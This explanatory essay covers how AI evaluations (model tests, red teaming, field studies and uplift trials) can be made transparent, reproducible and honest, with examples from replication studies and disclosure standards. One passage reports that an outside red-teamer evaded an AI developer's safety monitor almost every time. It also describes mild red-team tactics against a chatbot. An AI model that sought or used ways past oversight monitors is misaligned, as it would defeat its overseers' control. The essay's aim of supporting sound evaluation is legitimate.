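# Transparency, reproducibility and scientific integrity in AI evaluations, field studies and red teaming

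## What it means to check an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or what its use leads to. Developers run evaluations before they release a system, and governments and independent researchers run their own. The simplest evaluations put a fixed list of questions to the system and count the right answers. Others need people to use the system as they would at home or at work, or to try hard to make it misbehave. These tests cost more, their results vary more from one occasion to the next, and outsiders find them harder to check. In the position paper *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue for more testing of this kind and hold that every method of evaluation needs transparency, reproducibility and scientific integrity. Most people would accept these three requirements but disagree about what each one involves.

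### Model testing, red teaming and field testing

In one pilot, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, ran three kinds of test on a meal-planning chatbot (NIST, 2025).

Model testing means running a fixed set of prompts or tasks through a system, with no human testers. The first of NIST's eight prompts for the meal planner asked how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. Later prompts asked for the same meal for under $50, and for versions suited to a vegetarian, someone with nut allergies, and a patient with coeliac disease, who cannot eat gluten. A person or a program then marks which answers met the request.

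In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or break its rules. NIST told its red teamers to get a chatbot to include forbidden ingredients in a recipe or withhold food advice it should give, so needless refusals also counted as failures. A red teamer might pose as a professional chef, or mention an allergy once and then bury it under twenty other demands. The outcome depends on the testers' skill and patience as well as on the chatbot.

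A field test is a study of people using an AI system in real or realistic conditions. NIST's field testers planned a meal around their own diets and preferences, kept talking to the chatbot until they felt they had what they needed, and filled in a questionnaire, including a question about how likely they were to cook the meal.

According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing confirms claimed capabilities, red teaming stress-tests the application, and field testing investigates how people engage with it in regular use. Success in one kind of test does not guarantee success in the others. A meal planner could handle all eight fixed prompts, fail against a persistent attacker, and get middling results with ordinary users, who never attack it but sometimes forget to mention their allergies.

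A field test shows what people did with a chatbot, but evaluators need a comparison group to estimate what those people would have done without it. An uplift trial creates this group by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI. For example, a hundred people might plan a week of gluten-free meals with the chatbot while another hundred use cookbooks and a search engine. A dietitian then scores all the menus without knowing which group produced them. Because people were assigned at random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be explained by chance is evidence of the chatbot's effect. Researchers use the same design to study serious risks, including whether AI helps people with work that could lead to biological weapons.

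### Three ways to check a result

Suppose 200 people with food allergies each have one conversation with the meal planner. Annotators find a forbidden ingredient in 24 of the conversations, find none in 136, and cannot decide about the remaining 40. The evaluator reports a failure rate of 12% (24 out of 200).

In *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), the Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit that promotes open research methods, defines three separate checks that someone might run on that figure.

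Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data with the same analysis. A second researcher who counts the annotators' 200 labels as the evaluator did should arrive at 12%. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, by Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, gives coding mistakes, transcription errors and faulty record keeping as reasons why published results fail even this check. The check is impossible if the evaluator does not share the labels.

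Robustness means getting the same conclusion from the same data with a different reasonable analysis. Here the 40 undecided conversations matter. The evaluator counted them as safe. If another analyst leaves them out, the failure rate is 24 out of 160, or 15%. An analyst who works for an allergy charity might count every doubtful recipe as a failure, and then the rate is 64 out of 200, or 32%. All three treatments are defensible, and a reader who sees only the 12% cannot know how much hangs on the choice. (In AI the word has a second, unrelated use: a robust system is one that goes on working when circumstances change.)

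Replicability means getting a consistent result when asking the same question with new data. Replicating the meal planner study would take 200 new people and 200 new conversations. With samples of this size, chance alone can move a rate of about 12% by four or five percentage points in either direction, so a second study that found 16% would not contradict the first. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, likewise treats two studies as agreeing if their results are consistent given the uncertainty in what they measure.

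A result that passes one check may fail another. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that a project re-examining published claims across the social and behavioural sciences found its measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related. The project did not cover AI evaluations, but uplift trials and field tests borrow most of their methods from those sciences.

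Disciplines do not agree on the vocabulary. Barba's review *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) found three camps. Some fields treat "reproducible" and "replicable" as synonyms, some use them as defined above, and some use them the other way round. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing's main professional society, awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that it was swapping the definitions of "Results Replicated" and "Results Reproduced" to match other sciences. A "replicated" badge from 2019 therefore means that another team got the result with the original team's materials, while the same badge from 2021 means that the other team built its materials independently. In research on language technology, *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*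 (2021) found a "bewildering range" of terms, which some researchers apply to systems and others to results. The Center for Open Science says that its own "Reproducibility projects" collected new data and were therefore replications by its present definition.

An obvious way to check a model test is to send the same eight prompts to the same chatbot again. Under ACM's current definition, a different team that gets the same measurement with the same procedure and the same system has reproduced it. Under the Center for Open Science's definition, the rerun looks more like a replication, because the chatbot's new answers are new data. The second definition is more useful because it separates two kinds of check. Anyone with the prompts and access to the model can find out whether the failures recur, but checking whether the original evaluator counted them correctly requires the saved answers.

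### Why a reproducible result can still be invalid

Suppose the evaluator uses a short script, rather than a person or model, as the judge that decides whether an output counts as a success or a violation. The script searches each recipe that is meant to be gluten-free for the words "wheat", "barley" and "rye". A recipe with soy sauce passes, although most soy sauce contains wheat. Anyone who reruns the script on the saved recipes will get the same total. The result would probably replicate on new recipes too, but it wouldn't show whether a coeliac patient can eat the food.

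The National Academies illustrate this with an archery target. Three arrows close together in the outer ring are precise but not accurate. An archer who does not know where the bull's-eye is cannot treat a tight cluster as evidence of accuracy, because it may only reflect a bias shared by every shot. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, makes the same point about benchmarks, which can return the same score each time while systematically missing part of what they are supposed to measure. The survey also notes that a test too narrow to support a general label can still detect a real change. For instance, the keyword script could show that an update had cut the number of recipes with wheat flour without showing that the chatbot was safe.

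Validity is the general name for what the script lacks, and it comes in three kinds.

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. The script checks for three words, but it is meant to measure safety for people who cannot eat gluten. A questionnaire has a similar weakness. If field testers rate the chatbot's information from "inaccurate" to "accurate", their answers record how accurate it seemed to them, and a tester who doesn't know that soy sauce usually contains wheat may give the recipe full marks. An evaluator can support a claim of construct validity by showing that the test covers all the important cases, that its scores rise and fall with those of other tests of the same quality, or that its scores predict what happens in use.

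Internal validity concerns whether what the study varied caused the effect it measured. In the uplift trial, half the cookbook group might secretly use a different chatbot, which would shrink the gap between the groups. The developer might update the meal planner in the second week. The least confident cooks might drop out of one group but stay in the other. Any of these can spoil the comparison even though the evaluator assigned people at random.

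External validity concerns whether the result holds for other people, tasks, settings and systems. Findings from a study of English-speaking office workers planning dinners with one version of the chatbot may not hold for staff in a hospital kitchen, a parent shopping for a child with four allergies, or people using the next version.

Even the simplest evaluations often come with little evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks, drawn from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of this, known as construct validity, and even that count includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.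 These percentages are approximate, because the reviews required judgment and agreement between two reviewers of the same paper was moderate. In one of the paper's examples, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, even though the questions are public and the scoring is exact.

### Transparency and scientific integrity

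Transparency means that others can see what the evaluators did. Scientific integrity covers honest data and reporting, disclosure of the evaluator's interests, freedom from interference, and proper treatment of the people affected. The two support each other, but an evaluation can have one without the other.

Suppose the meal planner's developer publishes everything from its field test, including the instructions, the code and every conversation in full. Some testers described their illnesses and medication in those conversations and never agreed to publication. The developer also discloses that its contract with the outside evaluator allowed its marketing department to reword the conclusions. Both the lack of consent and the contract term are failures of integrity, even though the developer hid nothing.

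The red team of an independent laboratory with no financial tie to the developer might discover a phrase that reliably makes the chatbot ignore allergies. The laboratory would tell the developer, report honestly that the weakness exists, and keep the phrase secret until the developer has fixed it. Although the laboratory would have behaved well, outsiders could not check its claim and would have to rely on its reputation or on somebody else who has seen the evidence.

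Good reporting is also different from good method. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) divides rigorous work into six aspects, from background assumptions to final inferences, and for each it separates whether the researchers stated their choice clearly from whether the choice was sound. An evaluator who openly describes the three-word script has reported clearly but used an unsound method. The paper also treats reliance on unvalidated tests as a threat to scientific integrity, extending the term beyond misconduct and conflicts of interest. The Center for Open Science lists managing competing interests, using validated methods and keeping claims in proportion to the evidence as parts of credibility that repeating a study cannot establish.

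### What an evaluator has to record

Nobody can repeat a test from its headline figure alone. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), reports of AI trials often omit details such as model versions, prompts, settings and departures from the original plan. A usable record for the meal planner would contain at least the following.

| Item | What to write down | What can go wrong without it |
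|---|---|---|
| Model version and date | The exact version, and the days on which the test ran | The developer updates the model under the same product name |
| Settings | Options such as the degree of randomness in the model's choice of words | The same prompt gives steadier or wilder answers |
| Harness | The software around the model: tools, memory, hidden instructions, limits on length | A chatbot that can look up ingredients outperforms the same model without that tool |
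| Prompts or instructions | The full wording given to the model, the red teamers or the field testers | "Plan a meal" and "try to get nuts into the recipe" produce different conversations |
| Testers | How many, how recruited, their expertise, pay and time allowed | Dietitians notice failures that students miss |
| Judge | Who or what marked the answers, by what rules, and how often judges disagreed | A keyword script and a coeliac patient reach different totals |
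| Exclusions | Every conversation or person left out, and the reason | The failure rate moves from 12% to 15% |
| Analysis | The code, the planned comparisons and any change of plan | Readers cannot tell a planned result from a lucky one |

A record like this may be enough to check a study whose data and software are public, but those of AI evaluations often are not. The National Academies name proprietary data and code as an obstacle to transparency in science generally. A chatbot that runs on a company's own computers adds a further problem, because the company can withdraw it. Some entries in the table may also be unsuitable for publication, such as a red team's working attacks or a tester's medical history.

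### Four views and five questions

People who want trustworthy evaluations respond to these difficulties in four ways. Some would hold AI evaluations to the standards of scientific trials, with a plan published before the data come in, random assignment where possible, and open data afterwards. Others, concerned about dangerous capabilities, would show sensitive evidence only to vetted reviewers under confidentiality. A third group doubts that anyone can exactly repeat a test involving people, and would have evaluators document the context in enough detail for readers to judge where a finding applies. A fourth puts the evaluator's independence first, arguing that no method protects a result from a company that chooses, pays and can silence its own evaluator.

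The views are compatible on many points. They part over five questions:

- Can anyone repeat a field study once the model and its users have changed?
- Can red-team results be compared when different teams attacked different systems?
- Does the same test, run twice on the same system, give the same result?
- How far may evaluators go in making a test realistic at the expense of participants' consent and safety?
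- What do laws and official guidance require of evaluators and developers, and do disclosure rules work?

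## The case for holding AI evaluations to the standards of scientific trials

An uplift trial is an experiment on people, a kind of study that medicine and the social sciences have run for decades. Both tightened their rules after too many published findings proved unreliable. Some researchers want AI evaluators to adopt the same rules.

The case for scientific standards is stronger now that evaluations inform decisions about whether to release a model. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, made an early call for rigour in *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024). It noted that a decision not to release a model could cost the developer a great deal of money, and that the developer might challenge the decision in court. Apollo did not think evaluations could yet withstand that scrutiny. It compared the field to aviation, where pioneers at first struggled to fly reliably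 and regulators only later enforced standards backed by statistics.

### Flexible analysis and selective reporting

In the uplift trial of the meal planner, the dietitian could score the menus for safety, nutrition, cost, variety or ease of cooking. The evaluator could leave out people who gave up on the third day, or look only at beginners. Such choices of design and analysis can change a result, and they often go unreported. Methodologists call them researcher degrees of freedom.

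Researchers usually report a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect, and by custom they call a result below 0.05 statistically significant. If a chatbot makes no difference and the evaluator tests ten unrelated outcomes, the probability that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 by chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An evaluator who publishes only that outcome can give the false impression that the chatbot has an effect, even if every sentence in the report is true.

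Selective reporting does the same damage across studies. If ten companies run the trial and only the one with a striking result publishes, readers see a false effect even though every company analysed its data correctly.

Published research shows signs of both habits. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 89.6% of the claims in a sample of 200 papers were statistically significant, which fits a well-known bias towards positive results. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) found a cluster of published results just past the threshold for significance, which disappeared when other researchers reanalysed the studies.

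### What the replication studies of 2026 found

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites three findings to show how fragile published research can be. About half of published claims replicate, about a third of reanalyses closely match the original result, and about a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors. The original studies, all published in *Nature* in April 2026, support these figures, but each figure needs a qualification.

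Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. They got a statistically significant result with the same pattern for 49.3% of the papers and 55.1% of the claims. The typical attempt had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, so small samples do not explain the failures. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some of this drop would occur even if every researcher had behaved perfectly, because the project selected only positive results, which tend to include lucky overestimates. Thirteen ways of judging success gave replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

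In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues gave the data from each of 100 studies to at least five analysts. Only 34% of the reanalyses landed within a narrow band around the original result. This sounds worse than it is, because 57% fell within a band four times as wide, 74% reached the same conclusion, and 2% found the opposite effect. These results are somewhat reassuring for readers who want to know whether an AI tool helps at all, but not for those who need to know how much it helps.

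Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about 25% of 110 economics and political science articles from journals that require authors to share data and code. The errors included mislabelled treatment groups and large numbers of duplicated observations. Not all the errors changed a conclusion, but the checkers probably missed others because many authors had not shared their raw data.

None of these projects examined AI evaluations, so the case for applying the same rules to them rests on their similarity to the studies the projects did examine. Uplift trials require choices of model, prompt and harness on top of those a psychologist makes, so it would be surprising if the trials were more reliable than psychology experiments.

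It is harder to show that the rules work. Miske and colleagues found that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers, and that 53.6% of the papers they could check reproduced precisely. Papers from journals that require data sharing did better. This is a correlation, and strict journals may simply attract careful authors, but the trial guidelines treat it as evidence that requiring data sharing works. Brodeur and colleagues offer slightly stronger evidence. At journals that appointed editors to check data and code, much of the improvement in sharing came within the first year. This shows that sharing increased, but not that more results were correct.

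### Questionable practices in machine learning

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) describes 44 ways that machine learning researchers can make results look better than they are. Most fall short of fraud. The majority involve letting test questions leak into a model's training, choosing the most favourable of several set-ups, or describing results misleadingly.

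When Google launched its Gemini model, it compared a mathematics score that Gemini had earned by majority vote over 32 attempts with a score that GPT-4 Turbo had earned without the vote. On a widely used exam of general knowledge, the model Llama-65b scored about 30% lower under one evaluation harness than under two others because the harnesses formatted the prompts slightly differently. An evaluator who tries all three can report whichever score they prefer.

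Leech and colleagues also describe researchers who compare their system with a weak rival. Of the papers claiming that machine learning beats conventional ways of solving physics equations, 79% had used a weak comparison. An uplift trial can go wrong in the same way. If the evaluator takes away the cookbook group's search engine, the chatbot will look more helpful than it would in an ordinary kitchen.

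The list shows that these practices exist, but not how common they are. Its explanation is plausible: the people who design a system usually grade it too, and companies want attention and customers as well as accurate measurements.

### The 33 trial guidelines

The trial guidelines of May 2026 are the most detailed attempt so far to adapt trial methods to AI. They rest on five principles. Four come from a standard framework for experiments: construct validity, internal validity, external validity and statistical conclusion validity, which concerns whether the statistical evidence is strong enough to support the claimed effect. The fifth combines transparency, repeatability and verification. Strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. For example, a perfectly randomized trial would still give "a credible answer to the wrong question" if it used a keyword script to judge the menus.

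Many of the 33 guidelines are meant to keep the comparison fair. Researchers should measure people's AI experience and relevant skill before assigning them to groups, and record the software, the random seed and the person who made the assignment. Both groups should work in the same interface, with the AI features switched off for one group, so that researchers don't credit the model with the effects of a better layout. Graders should not know which group produced a piece of work. Researchers should also log effort, since people may try harder when they have a new tool.

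Other guidelines deal with people who ignore their instructions. Suppose 80 of the 100 people in the chatbot group use it, while 20 of the 100 in the cookbook group secretly use a similar chatbot. The chatbot group's menus score 6 points higher on average. The main result should be this 6-point difference between the groups as assigned, because excluding people who ignored their instructions would undo the randomization. As a secondary check, researchers can divide 6 by the difference in use, 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, to get 10 points. This estimates the effect on people who use a chatbot only when the trial gives them one. The estimate is valid only if the assignment affected the menus solely through chatbot use.

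The remaining guidelines mostly concern reporting. Researchers should give the size of an effect and its uncertainty, say what difference would matter in practice, and look in both groups for harms such as lost skills and over-reliance. They should disclose who controlled the design and publication, and whether an AI company supplied free access to its model. The paper also provides a template for claims. For the meal planner, the claim might be that among adults without dietetic training, assignment to the chatbot raised menu safety by 6 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 1 to 11) over one week, compared with cookbooks and a search engine. Any claim about professional cooks or next year's model would need more evidence.

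How strongly researchers may word a claim should depend on how far others have checked it. The guidelines define four levels.

| Level | What it requires | In the meal-planner trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | Researchers state whether they followed each open-science practice, and how | The report states that a registered plan exists and that the conversations are private |
| 2. Sharing | Researchers deposit and link the plan, data, code and materials | Anyone can download the anonymized scores and the dietitian's marking scheme |
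| 3. Verification | An independent party confirms that the materials are complete, that the code gives the reported results, and that the plan predates the data | An auditor runs the code and gets 6 points |
| 4. Repeatability | Independent teams redo the analysis, try other reasonable analyses, and repeat the study with new people | A second laboratory recruits new participants |

### The threshold of 0.005

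The trial guidelines lower the customary p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 for new claims that AI causes some effect. They allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. They also tell researchers to treat p-values as a continuous scale, with labels such as "suggestive" and "strong", which is a little inconsistent with having a threshold at all. The meal planner's 6-point effect has a p-value of about 0.02, which would count as significant in most journals but as suggestive at best under the guidelines.

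Lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 would reduce the share of discoveries that are wrong. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible effects of AI, of which 100 are real, using samples large enough to detect a real effect 80% of the time. At 0.05, they will find 80 real effects and 45 false ones, so 36% of their discoveries will be wrong. At 0.005, if they enlarge their samples to keep the same 80% detection rate, they will find 80 real effects and four or five false ones, so about 5% will be wrong. The stricter threshold also makes it harder to get a false finding by testing ten outcomes, cutting the chance from 40% to about 5%.

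A stricter significance threshold requires more participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, a trial needs about 100 people per group at a threshold of 0.05 and about 170 at 0.005. For an effect of 0.3, it needs about 175 and 300 respectively. The guidelines advise planning for effects in this range. They add that testing whether an effect differs between subgroups, such as beginners and experienced cooks, takes roughly four times as many participants.

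A strict threshold protects only against chance, not against secret chatbot use or a bad marking scheme. It also makes real effects easier to miss, which matters when the effect is dangerous. If a trial asks whether AI helps novices with work towards a biological weapon, requiring p < 0.005 for a "yes" favours the developer. The guidelines partly address this with equivalence testing, which requires researchers who claim that an effect is negligible to show that it is smaller than a stated size. For safety questions, that requirement seems to me at least as important as the threshold.

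### Preregistering an uplift trial

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, measures and analysis plan before seeing the data. For the meal planner, an evaluator following the trial guidelines would proceed roughly like this:

1. State the question and the expected mechanism, for instance that the chatbot will improve menus by flagging hidden sources of gluten. List ways the trial could fail, such as people ignoring the chatbot.
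2. Name one primary outcome, the dietitian's safety score, and the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
3. Calculate the sample size. For an effect of 0.4 standard deviations at the 0.005 threshold, this comes to about 340 people in total.
4. Fix both conditions: the exact model version, settings, harness and instructions for one group, and the permitted tools for the other.
5. Set the rules for admitting, assigning and excluding people.
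6. Write out the analysis, including the treatment of missing menus and any comparison between beginners and experienced cooks.
7. Decide what would pause or stop the trial.
8. Deposit the plan in a public registry, which records the date, before the first participant begins.
9. Log every departure from the plan as it happens, and separate planned analyses from later ideas in the final report.

The model may change during the trial. The best protection is to pin the version by arranging for the developer to keep serving exactly the same model until the trial ends. Where that is impossible, the plan has to specify what the trial is studying, such as the effect of a particular version or the effect of access to the product, whichever version the company is serving at the time.

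If the developer replaces the model after 120 of the 340 people have finished, the evaluator pauses enrolment, logs the date and checks the plan. If the trial concerns the product, enrolment can resume, because customers would have received the same update. If it concerns the old version, people who enrol later cannot help answer the question. In both cases the evaluator should compare chatbot users with cookbook users from the same period, since news of the update might tempt the cookbook group to try the new model. The report should give the planned analysis and a separate estimate for each version.

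The separate estimates from before and after the update will be imprecise. With 60 people per group before the update, the trial has only about a 27% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations at the 0.005 threshold. With the remaining 110 per group, it has about a 56% chance. Preregistration prevents the evaluator from choosing which version counts after seeing the scores, though it cannot restore the lost precision. Unannounced updates are worse, but an evaluator can watch for them by sending the model the same test prompts every day.

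*PREP-Eval v1.0* is a preregistration and reporting protocol for AI evaluations in general. Evaluators who follow it document and justify departures from their plans, partly so that readers can spot selective reporting.

### RAND's suggestions and the clinical checklists

A year before the trial guidelines, the American research institute RAND published a broader and more tentative set of proposals, *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025). It covers benchmarks as well as uplift studies of general-purpose AI (GPAI), and draws on machine learning, statistics, psychology, economics and biology. It is meant for developers, outside evaluators, policymakers and academics.

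RAND groups its suggestions by the four stages of an evaluation, and the meal-planner trial shows why the order matters. In the design stage, the evaluator chooses the outcome, the comparison group and the sample size. During implementation, the evaluator turns those choices into a working test by recruiting the sample, training the graders and getting the interface working. During execution, the evaluator runs the test and watches for dropouts and forbidden chatbot use. In the documentation stage, the evaluator records what happened for others to read. Later stages usually don't correct an early mistake. If a trial measured the wrong outcome, careful documentation won't fix that, though it may let readers notice.

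The trial guidelines build on this work. They give fuller instructions on AI use spreading to the comparison group and on recruiting enough people to study subgroups.

Medicine already has checklists for trials of AI, including two from 2020. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, which researchers write before a clinical trial. According to the summary in the trial guidelines, researchers must specify the system's intended use, its input data, how people interact with it, and how they plan to handle updates. CONSORT-AI covers the report that researchers write afterwards. It adds 14 items to CONSORT, the usual checklist for randomized trials, such as the version of the algorithm and how people worked with it. Readers can use the two together to compare what researchers planned with what they did.

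Both checklists are written for a medical setting with an established regulator and a fairly stable product. A hospital tool for reading X-rays fits that description better than a general-purpose chatbot. The trial guidelines nevertheless call for researchers to publish a completed copy of one of the checklists, which seems sensible because filling one in takes little effort and makes omissions visible.

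### The disavowed MIT paper

In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted the paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a study of about a thousand scientists at an unnamed American company, which had supposedly rolled out an AI materials-design tool to its teams in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Leading economists praised the work, and newspapers covered it.

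In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the paper's data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public server. MIT said that privacy law and its own policy prevented it from disclosing the outcome of its internal review, so outsiders do not know exactly what went wrong.

The study appeared to have much of what supporters of this view want: random assignment, a large sample and concrete outcomes. Many of the rules would not have exposed the problem. Someone who intends to invent data can preregister the study first, and invented results can easily meet a significance threshold of 0.005. Leech and colleagues call open code the only countermeasure to outright fabrication, but the code can be run on invented data too. Even a failed replication would have been inconclusive, because a second company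 would have had different scientists and a different tool.

Sharing the data would have helped more, because outsiders could have checked it for implausible patterns. The most useful rules in the trial guidelines call for records: details of the random assignment, objective logs of AI use, proof of ethical approval, and a statement of who supplied support. An auditor could have asked the company whether those records were genuine.

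However, the guidelines do not clearly require anyone to do so. At their third level, the independent party checks that the shared materials are complete, that the code works and that the plan came first. A fabricated dataset could pass these checks. Anyone who adopts the guidelines should also require that the data be traced to their source, particularly when the participating company is anonymous.

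### Cost and delay

Critics can fairly object that such trials take too long. By the time a trial with 340 participants, a pilot, blinded graders and an independent audit is finished, the developer may have already replaced the model. Small research groups may be unable to afford such a trial, which would leave the work to governments and the companies whose products need testing.

The guidelines acknowledge both problems and propose that the field make good practice easier through ready-made preregistration templates, sample-size calculators and training. They argue against a lighter version because the parts depend on one another. For instance, preregistration gives weak protection if researchers need not disclose all their outcomes.

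This second point goes too far. Recording the exact model version is useful even in a study that meets no other guideline, and the four levels of transparency already allow for differences in what studies can do. The levels also suggest a better reply to the objection, which is that a developer who needs an answer next week can run a small, unregistered study as long as the report makes a correspondingly weak claim.

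The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The paper states that nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves research, and it recommends expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses them to design studies or make policy. A funder asked to pay for 340 participants instead of 200 may reasonably want to see the pilot results first.

### Exploratory testing

Preregistration seems a poor fit for exploratory work such as red teaming, because testers cannot list in advance the failures they hope to discover. Requiring them to follow a plan might stop them from pursuing an unexpected answer that leads to a serious flaw.

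Supporters reply that preregistration restricts what researchers may call confirmed, and leaves them free to explore. A red team might notice that the meal planner forgets an allergy after twenty further demands. The transcript proves that this can happen, without a statistical test. But to support a claim that it happens in 30% of long conversations, the evaluator should write down the length of the conversations, the wording of the demands and the definition of a failure before running the test on new conversations. Reusing the original conversations would overstate the rate, because the team noticed the flaw in conversations where it happened to appear.

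Leech and colleagues think that evaluation suits preregistration better than the "chaotic" process of designing models, where researchers constantly change course. That is true of fixed tests and uplift trials, but less true when evaluators want to know the most a model can do. Apollo Research points out that new prompting techniques keep raising models' scores, so a plan that commits the evaluator to one prompt may badly underestimate a dangerous ability.

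Here the evaluator can preregister the search instead of the prompt. The plan would fix the hours of work, the number of attempts and the rule for stopping, and the report would include the failed attempts as well as the best one. An evaluator comparing two models should give both the same hours and number of attempts.

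## The case for showing sensitive evidence only to vetted reviewers

The trial guidelines encourage researchers to deposit their data and materials where anyone can download them. Suppose an uplift trial finds that a chatbot helps novices with work towards a biological weapon. If the evaluators followed the guidelines fully, their deposit would include the chatbot's most helpful answers, so any reader could get the assistance that made the chatbot dangerous.

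Supporters of controlled disclosure would show sensitive evidence only to vetted reviewers, but they don't think the public should simply trust developers' claims. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests and that Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. Supporters argue that a few qualified reviewers with full access can do most of the checking that publication would allow, without the harm that publication would cause.

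### Why evaluators withhold evidence

The strongest reason to show sensitive evidence only to vetted reviewers is that it can contain dangerous details. McCaslin and colleagues' examples include detailed instructions for acquiring a chemical or biological weapon or for completing a critical step of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. A test of hacking ability can also produce working attacks on software that nobody has fixed yet.

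Sensitive evidence sometimes needs to be kept from other AI models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses whether the company's model Claude Mythos Preview might take harmful actions of its own accord. Anthropic uses other models to monitor its work, and it left the details of known gaps in this monitoring out of the public version so that they would not leak into future search results and training data. The company admits that its protections rely "to a significant extent on security by obscurity". It did publish the result of an outside test, without explaining how to defeat the monitor. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring, and the monitor caught almost none of the attempts that used the best human strategy.

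Test questions can lose their value once they are public, because a model trained on the questions and answers may score well from memory. Some test designers add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find and remove copies. Anthropic says it uses these strings to keep public alignment tests out of its training data. The method fails if a developer ignores the string or someone reposts the questions without it.

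Limiting access to vetted reviewers also helps protect testers' privacy. Deleting names from the meal planner's conversations may not conceal the identity of someone who mentions a rare disease and a small town.

Protecting trade secrets is the most contestable reason for limiting evidence to vetted reviewers. Anthropic says it redacts text that would increase the risk of misuse, and also text that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". In the second case, the company stands to lose from publication and also judges how much the public would gain. Still, a developer that had to publish its methods to have a test checked might not invite the check, and confidential review removes that excuse.

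### Reporting a dangerous test with STREAM

STREAM is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in the documents that developers publish with new models, such as system cards. Eight people, including researchers from METR and Stanford, wrote it and revised it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies.

The first version has 28 criteria in six groups. Three criteria cover the threat the test is relevant to, nine cover how the test was built and marked, and three cover what the evaluators did to bring out the model's full ability. Another three cover the scores, five cover the comparison with human experts or another baseline, and five cover the conclusions. Some criteria apply only when people mark the answers, and others only when a model does. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion in full and half a point for meeting only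 its minimum.

Most of this information, such as the number of questions, the markers' qualifications or a confidence interval, is of no use to an attacker. One criterion covers what score would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose that score before running the test. In the standard's example, a developer decides in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems.

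A sample question is harder to publish. STREAM's example asks for a protocol to enhance a pathogen, with the pathogen, the trait and the steps blacked out. It still lists what a good answer must contain, gives the approximate length of the missing passages, and notes that the question is of about average difficulty. A reader can see that the test demands a detailed laboratory procedure rather than a textbook fact. If even a redacted version would reveal too much, the developer can omit the detail without losing credit. The report must then say that an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, has received the detail, and include a statement from that party.

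The first version of McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard covers only benchmarks, and they say that meeting it is not sufficient for red teaming or uplift studies. The standard assesses only the reporting, so a badly flawed test can earn full marks if the report lets readers see the flaws. For this reason, they warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. Even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat the test, because the model version or the harness may be private.

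In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They found seven criteria that none of the reports met, including the ones on sample questions, a full account of how the evaluators drew out the model's ability, and which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. For its best-documented test, OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at least partly met no more than 5 of 19 for any test.

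Secrecy explains only some of these gaps. Google's report left out human experts' scores, which other researchers had collected. Those scores suggest that the model beat experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest, although the experts took a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one correct option. When the test's designers later asked the models to select every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden an improvement. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that companies usually don't explain why strong results are compatible with safety. A developer could explain this without revealing anything about weapons.

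### The Oxford proposal for NeurIPS

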